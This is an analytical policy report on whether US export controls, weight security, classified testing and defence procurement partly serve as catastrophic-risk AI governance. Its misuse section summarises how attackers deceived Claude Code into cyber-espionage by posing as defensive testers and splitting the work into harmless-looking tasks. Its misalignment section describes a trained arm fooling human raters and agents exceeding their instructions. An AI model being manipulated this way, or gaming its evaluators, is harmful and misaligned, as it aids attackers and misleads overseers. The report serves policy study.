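# National-security AI tools as partial substitutes for catastrophic-risk governance

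## What would a substitute for catastrophic-risk governance have to cover?

Catastrophic-risk governance consists of rules and institutions that aim to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Few rules or institutions exist specifically for this purpose. But governments, above all that of the United States, restrict exports of AI chips, press developers to guard their models against theft, test models in secret, and set conditions on the AI that their armed forces buy. Officials designed most of these national-security tools to keep foreign adversaries from obtaining AI or using it against the country. Such a tool is a partial substitute for catastrophic-risk governance to the extent that it also does what that governance would have to do.

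### The tasks

The main concern is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that set out to prevent a catastrophe from them would have seven tasks:

1. stop foreign states from misusing AI systems;
2. stop everyone else from misusing them, people at home included;
3. prevent the theft of models;
4. detect and correct misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its developer and user did not intend) in released models;
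5. do the same during training and internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model, often before any public release;
6. restrain developers from racing one another at the expense of safety;
7. coordinate with other states.

A substitute would have to cover theft because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the developer placed around it.

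Internal deployment has its own entry because outsiders see so little of it. *Technical AI Governance*, an overview of the evaluation group Apollo Research's policy work, calls it a "critical blind spot" and notes that policymakers lack a uniform definition of loss of control. A workable definition is that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Misalignment is a catastrophic risk rather than just a product-quality problem because it could lead to such a loss of control.

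Racing is on the list because a developer can hardly stop it alone. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes companies whose valuations depend on visibly outperforming their rivals. Even a developer that knows it devotes too little to alignment finds it hard to move staff and computing power away from that competition. Governments that fear falling behind one another are in much the same position, which is why the list includes the seventh task.

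People who disagree about where AI is heading also disagree about which tasks matter most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* sorts opinion into three camps: those who think AI is overrated, those who see a powerful but "normal" technology that people and institutions will absorb over decades, and those who expect systems that could outstrip human abilities and escape control. Results in cybersecurity have made the first view hard to hold, at least in that field. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British and American government test from July 2026 on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. The strongest models crossed the whole network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The other two camps still disagree, and this affects what a substitute would have to cover, because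 someone who thinks of AI as normal technology will worry mostly about misuse and theft, and will be easier to satisfy with the tools that exist.

### The tools

Chip export controls require sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to certain countries, mainly China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. They are meant to limit the computing power a rival has to train and run frontier models.

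Model-weight security covers the physical, digital and staffing measures that stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying a model's weights. Developers guard their own weights with advice from the AI security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, but no agency fully runs this security.

In classified testing, government specialists examine a model for dangerous abilities, partly with secret test material. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA do this work, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the NSA a leading role. Developers take part voluntarily.

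Defence procurement rules are the terms that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, writes into its AI purchases. A buyer of that size can ask for tests, access or particular behaviour as a condition of sale. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, sets current policy for defence and intelligence agencies.

Most of the evidence on all four comes from the United States because most of the companies within their reach are American. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and they call every other country, to varying degrees, a "dependent state". Britain has a capable testing institute, but the leading developers and the designers of the best chips answer mainly to the US government.

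American documents from late 2026 need careful reading because the official term for AI changed. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) across the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order defines SI as whatever federal law already classes as AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, whereas AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their old wording, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser had sixty days to draft a new definition for Congress.

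In the names of offices and rules, the new term "SI" means the same thing as "AI", but usage is inconsistent. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) predates the order by nine years and was last revised the day after the signing. CAISI appears as CAISSI in FedScoop's October news item *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on State and Energy Department pages, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

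### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a spying operation that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

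Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it. They posed as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and they cut the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The agent then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected and tried out login credentials, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic put the agent's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. In one typical sequence the agent worked for one to four hours, after which a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. (It was not a flawless spy. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check what it gave them.)

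Despite the automation, people picked the targets and approved each escalation. Anthropic could therefore respond as it would to any intruder, and it banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. The case also shows that a tool can fail to stop even the kind of enemy it was designed for. The group did not need to smuggle chips or steal model weights because it was using a commercial product through accounts on Anthropic's service.

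Misalignment "can emerge organically from the training process without any adversary involved", according to the think tank CNAS, which gives two laboratory examples. In one, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people scoring it. In the other, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, as it had learned to do. During training, nobody could have distinguished this behavior from seeking the coin.

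These are toy cases, but they show two problems. Greater capability may increase the harm, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. A system can also pass its tests for the wrong reason, so that the fault appears only when circumstances change. In March 2026 CNAS wrote that misalignment had been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use. Later that year, AI agents exceeded their instructions in several real incidents. Commentators disagree about whether to describe these as models "going rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description and blame the people who removed safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment, but neither account involves an adversary.

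Tools for use against adversaries generally work by withholding something, such as a chip, a password or a contract. An American developer could comply with every such control by buying its chips lawfully, vetting its staff, securing its weights and selling nothing to hostile states, and still train a model that has the wrong goal. Compliance would not help in that case, because the danger doesn't come from a buyer or a thief. It would help to know how the training went and to have someone with the authority to stop it.

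The official aims of the American tools focus more on threats from adversaries and malicious users. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to harden information systems "against external threats" and to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". DualChem, the benchmark that FedScoop covered, is for judging the risk that models pose in chemistry, which depends largely on what a malicious user could do with them.

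A tool may catch problems its designers did not have in mind. CNAS points out that many detection and mitigation methods work against both enemy tampering and models that go wrong on their own, and that the two may produce similar behavior. A tester looking for tampering therefore has some chance of finding a model that went wrong without it. That chance differs from tool to tool and has to be measured.

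### Four measures of coverage

A tool's coverage has four parts. The hazard is the kind of harm it addresses, and the actor is the party whose conduct it governs. The stage is the part of an AI system's life when the tool applies, from training through internal deployment to release and use. Binding force is whether anyone has to comply and what happens to those who do not.

Nuclear power shows how a tool can score well on one measure and badly on another. In the United States a single agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses both the export of reactors and the operation of reactors at home. The two kinds of licence have about the same binding force, since in each case the company may not proceed without one. On the other measures they part ways:

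| Measure | Export licensing | Reactor safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Diversion of material or technology to weapons | Accidents and releases of radiation |
| Actor | The exporter and the foreign recipient | The operator at home |
| Stage | The transfer, with some conditions on later use | Siting, design, construction, operation and closure |
| Binding force | Legal requirement | Legal requirement |

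In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because a valve stuck and operators misread their instruments. Even perfect export controls would not have prevented this. A year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the export of an American reactor to the Philippines, for a site that critics thought was exposed to earthquakes and a nearby volcano. It concluded that its export review did not cover the health and safety of people living around the plant, and a federal appeals court upheld that position in 1981. The export licence was therefore no evidence that the reactor would be safe, even though it was legally binding.

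The United States had both nuclear export rules and reactor safety rules, so nobody had to ask whether the export rules could substitute for the safety rules. That question arises for frontier AI because the right-hand column of the table is mostly empty. AI also fits the left-hand column poorly. The Federation of American Scientists observes that nuclear technology began inside government with a small number of actors, whereas AI developed in private companies and spreads quickly. AI's risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, while export control and arms control developed around discrete items and known parties.

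It is easy to mistake a rule about one stage of an AI system's life for a rule about all of it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms on which developers release models to the public and pay too little attention to how organisations deploy and contain them. A model can do damage inside the company that made it before it is released.

### The claim

The claim at issue is that the four tools together already do enough of the seven tasks to count as a meaningful start on catastrophic-risk governance.

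The best support for treating national-security tools as a partial substitute is that they already exist. Dedicated federal governance still consists largely of demands and drafts. Giella reports that around the start of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by contrast, has licensing officers, enforcement agents and a budget. A spending bill that is not yet law would set aside $414.2 million for it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

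The tools have also remained in place through a change of party in the White House. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on AI chips in 2022 and founded the testing centre in 2023. The Trump administration revised the controls and renamed the centre, but abolished neither. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists argues that no AI policy will work unless governments can evaluate systems and interpret technical claims for themselves. Any future regulator would need people with these skills, and some are already gaining them through the national-security tools.

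Critics reply that money and staff are evidence of effort, and that the effort is directed at adversaries. The effort is also uneven: BIS's budget line is for protecting technology from foreign adversaries, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre that tests models as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Outsiders cannot easily check the results either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, but the public has little else to rely on while the framework is secret.

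The more serious criticism is that the tools could make some of the seven tasks harder. A government that treats AI as a contest has reason to rush its own developers. Executive Order 14409 names "global AI dominance" as a goal alongside security. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

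## What do chip export controls achieve?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and US law lets the Commerce Department decide which foreign customers may buy them. The controls carry legal penalties and reach companies worldwide, which none of the other three tools does to the same degree.

### How a chip comes under control

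The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power, is a convenient example. BIS looks first at performance. It takes the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers involved. The result is the chip's total processing performance (TPP). An H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800. (A separate test of performance per unit of chip area catches some smaller chips below that line.)

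Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. An exporter can ship an H100 to a German company in Germany without a licence, but not to China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's German subsidiary counts as Chinese. Some end uses require a licence even in a friendly country if the exporter knows about them. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid this requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

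BIS then decides each licence application under a review policy. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, while case-by-case review leaves officials free to approve. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the performance threshold.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The US government claims jurisdiction over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced chip factory does.

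Until November 2026, the export controls did not apply to renting chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could use one remotely in Malaysia. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

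### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, with limits on both processing performance and the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that computed about as fast but had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, which brought those versions under control too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance of about 2,400. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity.

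In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Trusted allies would have had easy access to chips, countries of concern would have been refused them, and all other countries would have had a quota of computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which was never enforced.

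US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. The government began requiring a licence for H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China itself restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, the administration approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Meanwhile, Congress was becoming more interested in restricting cloud access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found "mixed signals" about what the United States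 wanted.

Few H200s have since entered mainland China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. Chinese developers could instead rent chips remotely. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how they did so, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice.

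### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public comments on it. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

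Its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence before sending controlled chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews the applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it does not think these systems pose the same threat.

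Several details make the provision harder to evade, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sites that share workloads over a network count as one. An owner that later switches to Chinese customers needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. An American chip stays under control inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

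The licence applies to the chips, not to renting them. News summaries such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but Wiley's lawyers read it as narrowing the 2009 position without overturning it.

BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the American company would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from Malaysia.

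Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that want more American chips have more to lose from this penalty than those that already have all the chips they need.

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and narrowed the ways a chip factory can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

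### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is very little computing power by the standards of 2026. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The processors in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives each a TPP of about 40,000. Three hundred of these processors reach the threshold, and they fill a little over four standard racks of 72. (Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two of these processors, so the threshold is 150 modules.) *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the closely related B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100s each, which gives a similar figure of 303 chips.

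Nobody could train a frontier model on 758 H100s. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would take 758 H100s more than ten years at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The low threshold also covers companies that want to run an advanced model for many users, which BIS names as a concern alongside training. It also makes it impractical to avoid the threshold by dividing chips among sites. A customer that wanted 100,000 H100s would need about 130 separate data centres, and if it linked them for one training run, they would count together.

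The largest gap in chip export controls is within the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license.

Within days, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis tally of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled. Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licences, and the figure doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese developers have lost.

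### Smuggling

Smuggling is hard to measure because the successful cases stay hidden. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

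Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The two results overlap. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at around a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

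More than a third of the documented total also depends on one disputed case. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. Epoch AI counts the missing chips as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents in its list of cases. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later claimed to have located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

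Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis favour a higher figure. They believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that, by value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so the gap suggests that servers reached China through other countries. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 on some routes are hard to explain without AI servers. C4ADS (2026), which researches illicit networks, has mapped routes that were still active in September, including some that involved purchases by universities.

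Renting was the other major way Chinese companies got computing power despite the controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, estimates that total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

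These figures show that the controls leaked badly, but not that they failed, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought in an open market. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20 alone, a deliberately weakened chip, before the April 2025 restriction. They would presumably have spent much more on unrestricted chips.

### China's computing gap

Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of the data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with combined computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

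Two sites can't represent two countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap. But the count includes data centres of every kind and measures electricity, which China has plenty of, so it understates the difference in AI chips.

Chip production is a better national measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell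 AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

Export controls help limit Huawei's chip production. Somala and Bye argue that the most important are those on chipmaking equipment and memory, which Huawei needs to expand. Restrictions on selling finished Nvidia chips don't slow Huawei's factories, and may even help Huawei by guaranteeing it customers. If Chinese demand boomed, Huawei would be short of chips with or without controls.

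The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in hardware. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine as Washington cuts off Chinese access. The lead is weak evidence about the effect of chip controls alone, because Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. American companies moved to block distillation in the same month as the new chip rule, so if the lead grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

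The trouble that Chinese developers take to get Nvidia chips is more direct evidence that the controls restrict supply. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, one of China's best developers relied on a very roundabout supply chain, but the filings don't show how much scarcity slowed its work.

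By contrast, DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, released a model in September 2025, V3.2-Exp, that could run on Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day. Chinese chips can therefore replace Nvidia's for at least some of the work of running a model. Training a frontier model demands more of the hardware, and the release is not evidence that Huawei's chips can do it.

The evidence indicates that export controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. They have probably delayed Chinese AI developers, though nobody can say by how much, but they haven't kept those developers from building models close to the frontier.

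### From fewer chips to less catastrophic risk

BIS justifies the November rule by citing the threats that advanced AI could pose in the wrong hands, including better weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage. Supporters who care about catastrophic risk more broadly argue that China's models will be weaker with fewer chips. They expect that fewer actors will then be able to cause a catastrophe, and that American developers will have a longer lead, which they can use to make their systems safe.

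Restricting a country's chips only partly weakens its models, since China trails much less in models than in hardware. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. A state with an excellent hacking model but only a few thousand chips could attack fewer targets at once than a state with a million chips.

Defenders of chip export controls rarely mention one reason to think the controls limit the number of actors with dangerous AI capabilities. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone, including criminals and terrorists, can download and run. If the controls delay Chinese developers by six months, they also delay when a given dangerous capability becomes freely available. That leaves more time to fix software or screen orders for dangerous DNA. However, the controls do not stop people from misusing an American model through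 an ordinary account, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Claude Code in 2025.

Chip export controls do much less to reduce the risk of misalignment. They reduce the number of places where someone could accidentally train a dangerous system, but they don't restrict the American AI companies that are furthest ahead and therefore likely to encounter misalignment first.

The argument that export controls improve safety is weakest where it relies on the extra time they provide. The controls don't oblige anyone to use that time for safety, and BIS doesn't ask American developers to test more, wait longer or move staff to alignment in exchange for protection from Chinese competition. The government's stated priorities, dominance and speed, favor extending the lead instead.

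The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole, so even a company that wants to be careful would struggle to use it alone. A developer that is nine months ahead of Moonshot may be only weeks ahead of a rival in San Francisco, and if it pauses for safety work, the rival will overtake it. To use the nine months, American companies would have to slow down together, which would take an agreement among them or a law.

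At best, the lead over China that export controls provide would make it easier to pass a law regulating AI developers. "China will win" is one of the most common objections to such a law, and it carries less weight when China is further behind. The controls could therefore be very valuable to a government that also intended to regulate its own AI companies. Without that regulation, they would delay competition from China but leave the risks from domestic companies unchanged.

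### Is computing power the right thing to control?

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, dispute the underlying premise that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power that went into it, a belief they call the "LLM Mirage." They argue that officials adopted computing power as a stand-in for danger because officials can count chips and inspect shipments, and then forgot that it was a stand-in.

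Chip export controls miss some military and general-purpose AI. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that doesn't require a frontier model. Chinese companies have also trained strong general models, including DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

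Gupta and Reddie's objection is also political. They argue that because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it had no standard for judging a change in the threshold, so debate could shift from security to commercial advantage. They see the H200 decision as an example. They would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and measure it with regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as computing power.

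The best reply is that their military examples concern a different danger. A drone that recognises ships is a serious weapon, but it will not escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. The systems that might do either are, for now, mostly large general-purpose models, which do need enormous computing power. Feith argues that scale matters increasingly at the frontier, because developers need chips to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy what they build.

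The DeepSeek example is better evidence that the 2022 rule had a badly chosen threshold than that computing power is unimportant. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it based R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within that rule. The H800 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100. Together, DeepSeek's chips had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the amount that would now require a licence if the company rented it abroad.

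Officials can count chips before anyone trains a model, without the developer's cooperation. The tests that Gupta and Reddie propose require access to a finished model, which a Chinese developer is unlikely to grant before release.

Chip export controls are a reasonable way to limit foreign states' use of large general-purpose models, but they are close to useless against a small group with a specialised tool. Specialised biological models can be dangerous even when trained with far less compute than any frontier threshold, and a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models as developers learn to get more from each chip.

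### Bills before Congress

An agency can withdraw a rule as quickly as BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which is one reason some members of Congress want to put controls into law. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access itself, which could include access to chips inside the United States that the November rule can't cover. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act with tracking where chips go. The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten control over chip sales to China. As of early December 2026, all four were still bills.

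The quickest way to pass any of these bills is to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues said they expected the next legislation to be the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act.

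## Can export-control machinery oversee AI developers at home?

To keep chips out of China, American officials have to find out how many chips a buyer owns, where they are and who uses them. Overseeing AI developers at home would require much the same information. If export controls already produced it, domestic oversight could begin with existing offices and records.

### Where export law stops

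The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate exports from the United States, later transfers between or within foreign countries, and releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals on American soil, which the law treats as exports. This authority does not cover an American company's use of its own chips at home.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan finishes 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. If Nvidia ships them to a Malaysian cloud company, it needs a licence. If it ships them to Texas, it doesn't, because bringing goods into the United States is an import. An American developer can then use the chips in Texas to train any model it likes. It might need a licence to share controlled technology with a Chinese engineer on its staff, but that licence would concern the engineer and not the training. (Export law can still touch a developer at home, as an order against Anthropic showed in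 June 2026, but only by way of an export or a foreign national.)

### The reporting threshold of 2023

The Biden administration used a different law to cover domestic training. Its October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations in total. Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second had to report their location and computing power.

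In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring this reporting every quarter. Companies would have reported any activity above the thresholds, including training runs planned for the next six months, and then answered BIS's questions. BIS never issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the proposal.

Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's order, has no reporting threshold. Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that neither BIS nor CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the authority to make companies report AI incidents.

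In January 2024, the Commerce Department separately proposed that American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Once a provider had established that a customer was American, it would have had nothing more to check. The identity checks rested partly on an order about cyberattacks from the end of Trump's first term, not only on Biden's order. Biden left office without finalizing the proposal, and it seems to have gone no further.

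### Two thresholds compared

The 2023 threshold counted the operations in a whole training run. The November 2026 rule on remote access instead measures how fast a customer's chips can work, and its limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s. One way to compare them is to ask how long those chips would take to complete a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption:

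- 760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. The foreign-access rule therefore applies to a Chinese customer with about a fortieth as many chips. The 2023 threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, was higher still, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed.

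The two thresholds differ so much partly because they had different purposes. BIS wants to deny Chinese companies the capacity to run advanced models as well as train them, whereas the 2023 order was meant to inform the government about a few very large projects without burdening anyone else. The result is still lopsided. A supplier needs a licence to equip a Malaysian data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, while an American developer can train on 100,000 of them in Tennessee without reporting it under either measure.

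### What BIS can see now

Some export rules produce information about American companies, mostly as a by-product. The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), limits a seller's shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what it ships for use in the United States. The seller therefore has to count its domestic shipments, and BIS has a reason to ask for the figure. However, the figure is a single total for each product and doesn't show who bought the chips.

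The November 2026 rule comes closer to providing an inventory. Its exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries applies only if the exporter files reports, so BIS will learn how much computing power American cloud companies and AI developers are installing there. BIS will not get similar reports about the United States, where the largest sites are.

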